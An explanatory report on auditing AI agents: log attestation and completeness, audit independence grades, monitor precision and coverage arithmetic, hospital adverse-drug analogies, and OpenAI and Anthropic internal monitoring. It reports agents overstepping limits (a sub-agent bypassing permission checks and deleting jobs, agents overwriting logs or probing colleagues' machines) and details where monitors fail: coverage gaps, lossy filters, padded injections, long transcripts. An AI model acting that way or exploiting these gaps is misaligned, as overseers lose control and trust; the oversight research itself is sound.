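Sokolov has tested the procedure only with a software imitation of the chip, an invented log, and a short code in place of a measured model. The imitation accepted an unchanged system, flagged a changed model code, identified an old signature as expired, and rejected a substituted outcome. This shows that the steps work together, but it doesn't test the security of any real hardware.

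*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) implements attestation for the open-source agent OpenClaw using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These are a kind of trusted execution environment, which *AI Identity* (2026) defines as a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data while a program runs. The agent can attach a signed attestation document to an answer, and the user can check the document with Amazon's tools.

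An appraiser also needs to know what the approved code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a developer can prove that it ran its secret code, but attestation alone cannot show that the code has a particular property, such as logging every action. As a possible solution, the survey describes having a language model inspect the code inside the protected environment and release only its assessment. An embedded assessor with access to the code could also make this assessment. In either case, outsiders still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

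### What an intact log can leave out

Nothing described so far shows that a log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao first turns the firm's claim into a statement that an auditor can check: in March, every external email with an attachment had a recorded approval for that recipient and that file. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check, but it contains only three such emails for a period in which the company's mail gateway, run by a different team, recorded four.

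The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The hash chain cannot show which of these happened. Zhao would reach no verdict on that email until another record, such as the gateway's record of which program connected, identifies the sender.

Zhao also proves that no check that relies on the agent's log alone can avoid this problem. Suppose an agent logs two approved emails in a month. In one version of that month it sends nothing else, and in another it also sends an unapproved email that it doesn't log. The two logs are identical, with the same hashes and equally valid signatures, so any method that reads only the log must give the same result for both and cannot reliably confirm that every email was approved. Depositing the hash doesn't help, because it is the same in both versions.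 An auditor needs a record that the agent and its operators do not write, such as the gateway's.

The firm's statement is easier to disprove than to confirm. An auditor with a complete list of approvals can disprove it by finding one unapproved email, but confirming it requires independent evidence about every email sent that month.

An unaltered entry can also mislead. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name, but the server that issues approvals has no matching approval. The log accurately records a click in the chat window, which was not what the policy required. Other entries are false, as reviewers found in some agents' transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Kainan and Hershman (2026), who designed a signed record at the software company JFrog, acknowledge in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows who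 issued a statement, but not that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact.

Zhao's examples are teaching cases, not the output of real agent runs. But Zhao cites an experiment from the preprint *Hearsay*, in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. The sample is small, but the hash chain result is what we would expect from Zhao's proof.

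Several designs try to make omissions visible or impossible. *HANSARD* (2026) places separate recorders at five points, including every call to the model and every call to a tool. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes K-Veritas, which lets certain actions take effect only after it has saved a log entry for them. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request issues a receipt. Somebody could still withhold a receipt, so the paper suggests sending copies to several independent logs. These designs reduce the number of places where an event can disappear, but an action that avoids all the chosen points will still be missing from the log.

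Sometimes the recorder captures only part of an event. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* reports on a company that hashed pages at 3,413 public web addresses. The company excluded 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. Each hash was correct for the part the software had read, but an outsider could easily have mistaken it for evidence about the whole page.

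### Grading an audit on three scales

The same paper proposes a protocol that grades an audit's independence on three scales from 0 to 3. P (principal) measures how independent the people who control the auditor are. S (substrate) measures how far the auditor and the audited system avoid sharing components that could make both fail together. E (evidence) measures how powerful an adversary would have to be to alter the records without detection.

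| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | The agent or its operators review their own work | A second team with the same reporting line | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
| S | Same model version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | No shared learned component, and an independent source of data |
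| E | The agent's own account | Provider's logs, which the agent cannot alter unnoticed | Signed records with hashes that an outsider has witnessed | Records from attested software, which expose invention by the provider |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the argument that an adversary will attack the weakest part of the audit. Auditors must report separately what each important record covers, because a high E grade doesn't show that the record is complete.

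With an ordinary developer log, the developer stores unsigned records on its own servers, and an internal safety team reviews them using the same model and tools as the agent. This audit scores P = 1, S = 0 and E = 1, for an overall grade of 0. If the agent can overwrite the log file, as in the tests by Pirch and colleagues, E should also be 0.

Now suppose the recorder signs each entry and sends it immediately to an outside firm, which stores it and deposits the hashes with a witness. The developer pays the firm, which reviews the records with another vendor's model and its own tools. This audit scores 2 on all three scales. E is no higher because the developer's software still writes the entries and could create a false one before signing it. If the firm used the developer's model and tools instead, S and the overall grade would both fall to 0, even though the log would be just as secure.

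The paper estimates the effect of these differences by calculating the share of the agent's missed faults that each audit would catch and report. It assumes that the agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause that also affects a reviewer running on the same model. That reviewer would then catch 9.9% of the missed faults. If the internal team reports 60% of what the reviewer catches, the internal audit catches and reports 5.9% of the missed faults. This figure applies to two classes of fault, hidden instructions that suppress a warning and duplicate invoices. The internal audit catches none of the faults in the other two classes, which are an operator rewriting the log and secret coordination between the agent and the reviewer. The external audit catches 90% of the rewritten logs and 45.8% of the faults in each of the other three classes.

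The paper assumes these inputs rather than measuring them, and other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7% instead of 5.9%. The result depends even more on which faults are on the list. The external audit catches no cases in which a provider invents records before depositing their hashes. That fault clearly belongs on the list for a log meant to check a developer's own reports.

The overall grade can also mislead. An internal team that used attested records and shared no learned components with the agent would get an overall grade of only 1, because its P score is 1. In the paper's calculation, it would catch at least 51.6% of every original class of fault, compared with 45.8% for the external audit at grade 2. Readers therefore need all three scores, which the protocol requires auditors to publish.

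Nobody has yet measured how well the protocol's grades predict what real audits of agents find. The company that hashed the web pages has applied the protocol to its own systems and gave itself 2 for both P and E, but that self-assessment has a P of 0 by the protocol's standard.

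## Measuring false triggers, coverage gaps and disagreement between two records

An intact log is of little use if the monitor behind it saved the wrong sessions. (A session here is one run of an agent, from the user's request to the end.) Four rates describe how well a monitor chooses:

- Coverage is the share of sessions that the monitor can see at all.
- The detection rate is the share of reportable events within that coverage that the monitor flags. Statisticians also call it recall or sensitivity.
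- The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary sessions, meaning those with nothing reportable in them, that the monitor flags anyway.
- Precision is the share of flags that contain something reportable. All other flags are false triggers.

The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary sessions that a monitor flags, while precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A monitor can therefore have a very low false-positive rate and still have very low precision. People often confuse the two measures because both concern false triggers.

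### How a low false-positive rate can bury reviewers

Suppose a developer's agents run one million sessions in a month, and 20 of them contain a reportable action. The monitor covers every session, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Reportable action | Nothing reportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 998,980 | 998,982 |
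| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor wrongly flags one ordinary session in a thousand, but there are so many ordinary sessions that fewer than 2% of the flags mark real events. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing the month's flags would take 170 hours, or more than nine hours for each real event. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 55,000.

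Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of sessions that contain a reportable event, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. When π is very small, the false flags, counted in the second term of the denominator, far outnumber the true ones.

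Computer security has had the problem of false triggers for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising it as the base-rate fallacy, and cites a large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

A much cruder monitor can have far better precision if the events are common. Gandhi and Bates, in *Computer Adverse Drug Event (ADE) Detection and Alerts*, describe hospital software that looked for signs that a drug had harmed a patient. It caught 66% of the cases and wrongly flagged 39% of the others, yet 34% of its flags were correct. These rates imply that about 23% of the cases involved a drug injury.

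For the same reason, tests of AI monitors can be misleading about how they will perform in use. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in mixed test sets. They then tested several detectors on records of agents' tool calls. One scored respectably, ranking a random attacked session above a random ordinary one 88% of the time. At the threshold they had set in training, it caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of ordinary sessions. If attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, its precision would have been 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If they had hijacked 0.1%, its precision would have been 0.4%.

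*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) contains a similar correction. Its detectors of failed agent runs had a precision of about 97% to 99%, but 87% of the runs in the test had failed. By the paper's calculation, one detector set to a false-positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

The false-trigger rate also depends on what the ordinary sessions are like. The detector in the 2% example flagged 12% of plainly benign sessions, but 39% of harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were plainly benign and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A company whose agents do a lot of security testing might therefore get far more false triggers than one whose agents book meetings, even with the same monitor.

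The example so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, which is optimistic. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, experienced human analysts recognise about 85% to 90% of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. If reviewers did equally well on the 1,018 flags in the example, they would pass on about 16 of the 18 real events and about 250 false ones, so only about 6% of the cases they passed on after a month of work would be real.

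### Where to set the threshold

Many monitors give each session a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more events and creates more review work. These invented settings show what the trade might look like for the same million sessions:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Events caught | Events missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
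| Low | 95% | 1% | 19 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 12 | 8 | 100 | 10.7% |
| Very high | 30% | 0.001% | 6 | 14 | 10 | 37.5% |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one catches one more event and adds 9,000 false flags. That might be worthwhile if the event were an agent copying itself to an outside server, but probably not if it were an agent opening the wrong folder. A monitor can therefore use different thresholds for different kinds of event.

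*SIR-Bench* combines the detection rate and the share of false alarms correctly dismissed into one score. It weights detection nine times as heavily, arguing that a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm to security. By that score, the low threshold is the best in the table (0.95, against 0.91 for medium and 0.62 for high), because dismissing 99% of ordinary sessions scores almost as well as dismissing 99.9%. If we replace the share dismissed with precision and keep the same weighting, the high threshold scores best. The benchmark applies its score to alerts that another system has already selected, where the problem is less extreme. For raw sessions, precision is the better guide, because false alarms can do indirect harm. Gandhi and Bates warn that many trivial warnings might lead hospital staff to ignore all warnings, including the important ones.

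*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by how many alerts the team can handle. This is sensible for a team with fixed staff, but it can hide a failing monitor. To test the effect of unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from two detectors. The false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% in one and from 4.5% to 74% in the other. In a further test, on a new kind of work with entirely new tools, they reset the thresholds to restore the original volume of alerts. The second detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, in a calculation that assumed a 2% attack rate. Reviewers would have seen about as many alerts as before and had no reason to suspect that the monitor was missing most attacks.

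A developer that can raise an independent log's threshold can reduce the number of recorded events without altering any entries, and the hash chain will still pass every check. The outside party should therefore set the threshold itself, or at least receive a record of every change to it.

### What a coverage gap does to the figures

Now suppose the monitor can see only 80% of the sessions, because the rest run on machines without a recorder. If reportable events are equally common everywhere, 16 of the 20 fall within its coverage and it catches 90% of these, or 14.4 on average. The expected detection rate for all events is

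0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

The number of false flags also falls by a fifth, to 800, so precision remains at 1.8%. Reviewers who look only at the flags would not notice that the monitor now misses more than a quarter of the events, up from a tenth.

The 72% depends on the assumption that events are equally common in monitored and unmonitored sessions, which may well be too optimistic. A developer might try out its newest agents on the machines that have no recorder yet. If 10 of the 20 events occurred in the unmonitored fifth of the sessions, the monitor would catch nine of the other 10, or 45% of the total.

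An outsider needs a count of sessions that doesn't come from the monitor to calculate coverage. Billing records from a cloud provider might help, although they measure computing time rather than sessions. Without such a count, a developer can truthfully report a 90% detection rate that leaves out a whole class of machines.

### Estimating how many events neither record contains

In the worked example we knew that the monitor had missed two events, but in practice nobody knows how many events a monitor has missed. A random 1% of the unflagged sessions would almost certainly contain neither event. Planting test events can measure the detection rate, but only for the kinds of event that somebody thought to plant.

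A second record offers another way. Ecologists use it to count animals they cannot see all at once: they catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many of a second catch carry the mark. With two records of events, the estimate of the total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events in the two records and m is the number in both. Suppose the independent log contains 40 events and the developer's reports contain 20, of which 10 are in both. The log contains half of the reported events, so we estimate that it contains half of all events. Since it has 40, the total is about 80.

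| | In the reports | Not in the reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Not in the log | 10 | 30 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The two records together contain 50 different events, so about 30 are in neither. This estimate is based on only ten matches. With a standard correction for small samples, the 95% range for the total number of events is roughly 50 to 100, and that range doesn't account for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong.

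Both records must cover the same systems and period and use the same definition of an event. Every entry must record a real event. If ten of the log's unmatched entries were false triggers, the correct estimate would be 60. Reviewers must also match the entries correctly. If they overlooked two of the ten matches, the estimate would rise to 100.

The assumption most likely to fail is statistical independence, which means that an event's presence in one record does not affect its chance of being in the other. This is different from whether the developer controls the log. Even if an outside company ran the log without any influence from the developer, both records might favour the same events because those events are conspicuous. For instance, a car crash violent enough to fire the airbags is likely to end up in every record.

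This makes the estimate too low. Suppose there were really 220 events, of which 20 were conspicuous and 200 were quiet:

| Kind of event | Real total | Log's detection rate | Reports' detection rate | In the log | In the reports | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 75% | 60% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Quiet | 200 | 12.5% | 4% | 25 | 8 | 1 |
| All | 220 | | | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The totals are again 40, 20 and 10, so the formula again gives 80 events, with 30 in neither record. The real number in neither record is 170. Estimating the two kinds separately gives the right answer here, but the figure for quiet events depends on a single match, and one more match would have halved it.

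The same error is more extreme if the developer reads the outside log before writing its reports. If all 20 reported events came from the log, the overlap would be 20 and the formula would give a total of 40, which would imply that the log had missed no events. The developer should therefore submit its report before it sees the log.

The estimate can also be too high if the two records tend to capture different events, so that few of them match. A network recorder might catch data transfers that no employee noticed, while the developer's reports mainly describe complaints from users. The formula also leaves out any events that have no chance of entering either record, such as those on a machine with no recorder and no user.

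### Drug injuries in a hospital

*Identifying Adverse Drug Events* (Jha, Kuperman and colleagues, 1998) compared three ways of finding injuries caused by drugs in nine medical and surgical units of one hospital over eight months. In the first, a computer program searched patients' data for warning signs, such as an order for the antidote naloxone, and a trained reviewer then checked the patient's records. In the second, other reviewers read patients' charts intensively without using the program. In the third, nurses and pharmacists reported injuries voluntarily, with prompting from the researchers. The program and the chart review ran independently, and neither set of reviewers saw the other method's results.

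| Method | Injuries found | Share of the 617 known injuries | Staff hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer monitor | 275 | 45% | 11 |
| Chart review | 398 | 65% | 55 |
| Voluntary reports | 23 | 4% | 5 |

Only 76 injuries appeared in both the monitor's results and the chart review's. By subtraction, at least 20 of the 23 voluntary reports described injuries that neither of the other methods had found. Finding each injury took roughly an hour and a half of work with the monitor, compared with nearly five hours with chart review. Of the injuries the monitor found, 51% were severe, compared with 42% of those found by chart review.

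The monitor produced 2,620 alerts, or nearly ten for every injury it found. Jha and colleagues put its precision at 16% in the first eight weeks and 23% in the last eight, after they had changed some of the rules. These percentages may be higher than one in ten because several alerts can point to the same injury. Precision also depends heavily on the trigger. In a review, Handler, Altman and colleagues found that precision ranged from 3% for low potassium in the blood to 50% for the best trigger. Removing the weakest triggers could save a lot of work, but it would also miss any injuries that only those triggers detect.

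Applying the two-record formula to the monitor and the chart review gives

275 × 398 / 76 ≈ 1,440 injuries

On this estimate, the monitor found 19% of the injuries instead of 45%, and more than 800 were in neither record. Jha and colleagues concluded more cautiously from the small overlap that there may be more injuries than earlier studies had reported, and that different methods find different kinds. The second conclusion weakens the estimate, because overlap is a poorer guide to the total when each method tends to find different injuries. The voluntary reports provide a rough check. If there were 1,440 injuries, each equally likely to be reported, the other two methods should have found nine or ten of the 23 reported ones, but they found three at most. Staff were probably reporting a different kind of injury, so 1,440 is a rough figure at best.

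Petratos, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Computerized Adverse Drug Event Monitoring Systems*, applied the formula to ten years of data from a hospital in Salt Lake City. Pharmacists confirmed 3,386 injuries from a monitor's 40,025 alerts. The hospital's coders also assigned diagnosis codes to patients' records after discharge, and the researchers estimated that these codes identified 2,604 injuries that had happened in the hospital. With 657 patients in both records, the formula gives 13,420 injuries. The researchers add the two methods' shares and conclude that together they found about 45% of the total, but this counts the 657 twice, and the correct figure is about 40%.

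Matching cases between the two records was a bigger problem. When Petratos and colleagues compared 342 of the shared cases, the records agreed at least partly on the drug in only 62%. Each of the others might be one injury that two people described differently, or two injuries to the same patient. If only 62% of all the shared cases counted as matches, the overlap would fall to about 407 and the estimate would rise to about 21,600.

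Tinoco, Evans and colleagues compared computer surveillance with chart review for detecting hospital infections and drug injuries. The two methods agreed on 26% of the infections but only 3% of the drug injuries. Putting their figures into the formula gives a total of 1.2 times the known infections and almost nine times the known drug injuries. Because the overlap was so small for drug injuries, a few more matches would greatly change the drug injury total. The software missed events for which the hospital had no coded information, and a lower threshold would not have closed these coverage gaps.

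### What carries over to AI agents

The hospitals made and held all of these records, so the studies don't test outside control of a log. They show that triggers and people's reports are poor substitutes for each other. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* found drug injuries at 37 times the rate of the hospital's voluntary reports. But *Voluntary reporting and computerized surveillance work best together*, a summary of a study by Ferranti, Horvath and colleagues, recommends keeping both methods because they overlap very little and find different kinds of injury. An AI developer's staff may likewise know about events that no trigger covers.

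The hospital percentages don't carry over to AI agents. Petratos and colleagues estimated that 5.5% of patients had a drug injury, while reportable actions by AI agents may be thousands of times rarer, as in the example of 20 in a million. A monitor with the same detection and false-positive rates would therefore have much lower precision. Developers also differ from nurses filling in report forms, because they may have their own monitoring, for which some companies publish figures, and may have commercial reasons to leave an event out.

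Unlike a drug, an attacker can also adapt to an AI monitor. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text that attackers had planted in agents' tool results, one detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. The detector had learned to associate short results with attacks. They did not test whether the longer text would still have hijacked the agents.

The greatest difficulty is the lack of an agreed definition of a reportable AI event. A hospital reviewer has a fairly clear question to answer, which is whether a drug harmed the patient. Even so, Petratos and colleagues say that there is no single gold standard for finding such injuries. With an AI agent, reviewers may disagree about whether to count a failed attempt, such as the OpenAI agent's attempt to connect to other employees' machines, or an action that broke an instruction but harmed nobody.

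These choices can change the results more than improving the monitor would. Suppose 180 of the 1,000 false flags in the first example were for agents that used access nobody had given them but caused no harm. If these cases count as reportable, precision rises from 1.8% to 19%, even though the monitor and its flags are the same. The detection rate becomes unknown, because nobody has counted such cases among the 998,982 unflagged sessions.

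Abbasi and colleagues tested one of their detectors on the public benchmark AgentDojo. It ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When they added 4,987 unsuccessful attacks to the harmless group, the figure rose to 63%. The benchmark's labels are also debatable. If an attack is meant to stop an agent from working, AgentDojo counts the attack as successful whenever the agent fails to complete the user's task, even though the agent might have failed without it.

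A developer and an outside reviewer can reduce these disputes by agreeing on definitions in advance, writing down example cases, and having two people separately classify the same sample of flags. They should then publish the counts behind each percentage, including how many sessions the monitor could not cover and how many flags nobody reviewed. Readers who prefer a stricter or looser definition could then recalculate at least the precision themselves.

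## Monitoring of AI agents inside the companies that build them

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI agents for much of their own work, including safety research and the training of new models. Both companies worry that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend, could sabotage this work. They therefore monitor their agents and have published some of the results. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a study from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the method they share. In offline monitoring, a second model, the monitor, reads the agents' transcripts after they have acted and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

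The monitors and their records belong to the developers, and outsiders have checked only parts of the two systems. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

### What the two companies have published

OpenAI's figures are for coding agents and date from earlier in 2026, when its monitoring system had been running for five months. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It read everything the agents saw and did, including their written reasoning. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage.

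The monitor had read tens of millions of trajectories (the sequence of steps in each agent's run), according to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. That is about 46 a week, and at most one in 20,000 trajectories if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, and it is unclear how many of the rest were real misbehaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

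Anthropic's most detailed account of this monitoring is its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, which covers events up to 15 July. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of the monitoring, and a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), tabulates the sampling rates. Anthropic runs two monitors on the traffic of most internal users. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the agent's model writes, while the other, based on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompts the model received.

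| Kind of internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
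| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Whether an action is suspicious often depends on the prompt. An agent that writes "deleting the old backups" may be following an employee's request or ignoring one, and a monitor that reads only the output cannot tell which. Anthropic therefore sends everything the first monitor flags to the second. According to the security blog, roughly half of the text from common agent software reaches the second monitor at some point.

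Both monitors send their output to further software, which removes common kinds of false positive and summarises the rest. It passes the most concerning actions to researchers, who read about 50 trajectories a week and escalate some of them. The two companies' figures compare as follows, with "Not given" where the accounts described here contain no figure.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 99.9% of internal coding traffic | From 0.02% to all, depending on the traffic |
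| Volume reviewed | Tens of millions of trajectories in five months | Not given |
| Flags | About 1,000 of moderate severity, none of the highest | Not given, but people read about 50 trajectories a week |
| Confirmed cases | Not given | Not given |
| Delay | More serious cases reach a human within 30 minutes | Not given |

The weekly figures, about 46 for OpenAI and about 50 for Anthropic, measure different things. OpenAI counts alerts, which should rise if agents misbehave more often. Anthropic's figure is closer to a set amount of material to read each week, so it could stay at 50 even if misbehaviour doubled. The coverage figures aren't comparable either, because OpenAI's applies only to coding.

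Anthropic's report describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of running jobs. Staff discovered the incident because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because it has no record to check. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks.

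The sampling rates may already be out of date. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, but it gave no new rates. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 filing that its monitoring does not reach every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour.

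In the August post, Anthropic also admits to a gap in its monitoring of evaluations, the tests in which staff or outside partners measure what a model can do. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It later went back through the old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer review. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read them, and Anthropic relied on its own models for much of the work. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

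### From a flag to a human reader

Both companies test whether their monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff create to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot tell from the published results how effective either system is overall.

It objects that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged the synthetic attacks, but not how often the attacks reached a person. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic feeds in 100 synthetic attacks and the monitor flags 95. A filter keeps 40, and the summarising tool ranks 30 of the 40 high enough for the researchers to read. The flagging rate is 95%, but only 30% of the attacks reach a human. An outsider who knew only the flagging rate could not tell this system from one in which people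 read all 95.

Anthropic's August report partly answers the objection. By Mowshowitz's account, the second-stage filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but it also discards many true positives, and in two cases most of them. Without the filter, Anthropic would have far more false alarms to review. If 50 a week remain after filtering, there were 9,250 before it, and reading those at ten minutes each would take about 1,500 hours a week. Mowshowitz thinks the loss is probably acceptable if the filter discards true positives more or less at random, since enough would still get through. But he worries that the losses may follow a pattern, in which case the system could miss one kind of misbehaviour almost every time.

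OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. GovAI points out that this comparison shows little about how much the monitor misses if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave obviously 30 times and subtly 300 times, and the monitor catches all of the obvious cases and 10% of the subtle ones. If employees notice only the obvious cases, the monitor will flag everything they report but still miss 270 of the 330 cases.

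The number of employee reports also matters. If employees filed only five, a monitor that catches 55% of such cases would still catch all five about one time in 20. With 50 reports, a monitor would need to catch about 94% of cases to have the same chance of catching them all.

GovAI recommends four figures that companies should report and one condition that their tests should meet:

| Recommendation | What an outsider could calculate |
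|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | The chance that a monitor sees an attack at all, and where it would not |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review | The detection rate of all the automated stages together |
| Report the share of those reviewed attacks that the reviewers escalate | How often people dismiss a real attack, and the overall chance of detection |
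| Report the time between an attack and its detection | How much an agent could do before anyone responded |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to plausible real ones | Nothing directly, but without this the test results may not apply to real attacks |

The overall chance of detection is the product of the first three figures. If a company monitors half of its agents' activity, sends 30% of synthetic attacks to human review and escalates 80% of those, the result is

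0.50 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 12%

An agent that made ten separate attempts would then have a 72% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.88¹⁰). One of Anthropic's arguments that the risk is low, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that monitors would catch it at least once. This argument holds only if each attempt has a separate chance of detection, and the chance would be zero if all ten attempts took place on an unmonitored machine.

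There is some evidence that human review needs measuring too. In 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flaws in the environments where it trains its models, and human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives. Flawed environments then stayed in training longer than they should have, and Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. These monitors were separate from the system that reads agents' transcripts, but the reviewers' task was similar.

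Delay matters because an agent that issues one command every ten seconds can issue 180 in half an hour and about 60,000 in a week. OpenAI's disclosure of its 30-minute figure is therefore useful, although its alert about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came late.

### False triggers in long transcripts

Synthetic attacks measure what a monitor misses. A company also needs to know how often the monitor flags harmless work, and this can change with the length of the transcript. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this with a task from a public benchmark, in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They padded the transcripts with irrelevant searches of emails and files, up to more than 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). They then made matching harmful and harmless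 versions, with four kinds of violation:

- The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the right one.
- The agent pays the wrong person, after the user has named the recipient only by role.
- The agent splits a forbidden payment of $9,500 into three smaller ones.
- The agent spends money from a budget that the user has ruled out.

The monitor gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5, without seeing the agent's reasoning. Yang and colleagues then calculated the suspicion gap:

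gap = average score of harmful transcripts − average score of harmless transcripts

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap narrowed as transcripts grew longer and almost vanished above 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors could give harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones. Changing the threshold would then help little, because harmless and harmful transcripts would cross it at similar rates.

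Some monitors refused to score transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 100% of the split-payment transcripts shorter than 40,000 tokens and 80% to 87% of the longer ones. It often treated the request to judge the payments as a request to help with money laundering. If a company counts such refusals as flags, its reviewers get many false alarms, but if it ignores them, those transcripts go unmonitored.

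Yang and colleagues improved the results by having one model list the relevant facts in neutral language and another score the list without seeing the transcript. For most kinds of violation, this restored the gap to more than 1.5 points in transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. However, the comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the model that listed the facts had separate instructions for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had one general prompt. A company monitoring its own agents doesn't know in advance which violation to look for. The general prompt also stated that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious in themselves, which may explain why the ordinary monitor was lenient about spending from the wrong budget.

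The experiment used one artificial task and models from the Claude 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, all older than the monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic describe. Its error rates therefore don't apply to the companies' systems. The experiment still gives the companies a good reason to include long, harmless transcripts in their tests and to publish how many of them the monitor flags.

Results from one pairing of agent and monitor may not apply to another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave agents a second task alongside an ordinary one and asked another model, the monitor, to detect it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes how accuracy depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 as monitors, while its strongest internal model was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5, which was well ahead of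 Opus 4.6. OpenAI avoided this mismatch by using one of its most powerful models as the monitor, but a monitor so closely related to the agents may share their blind spots.

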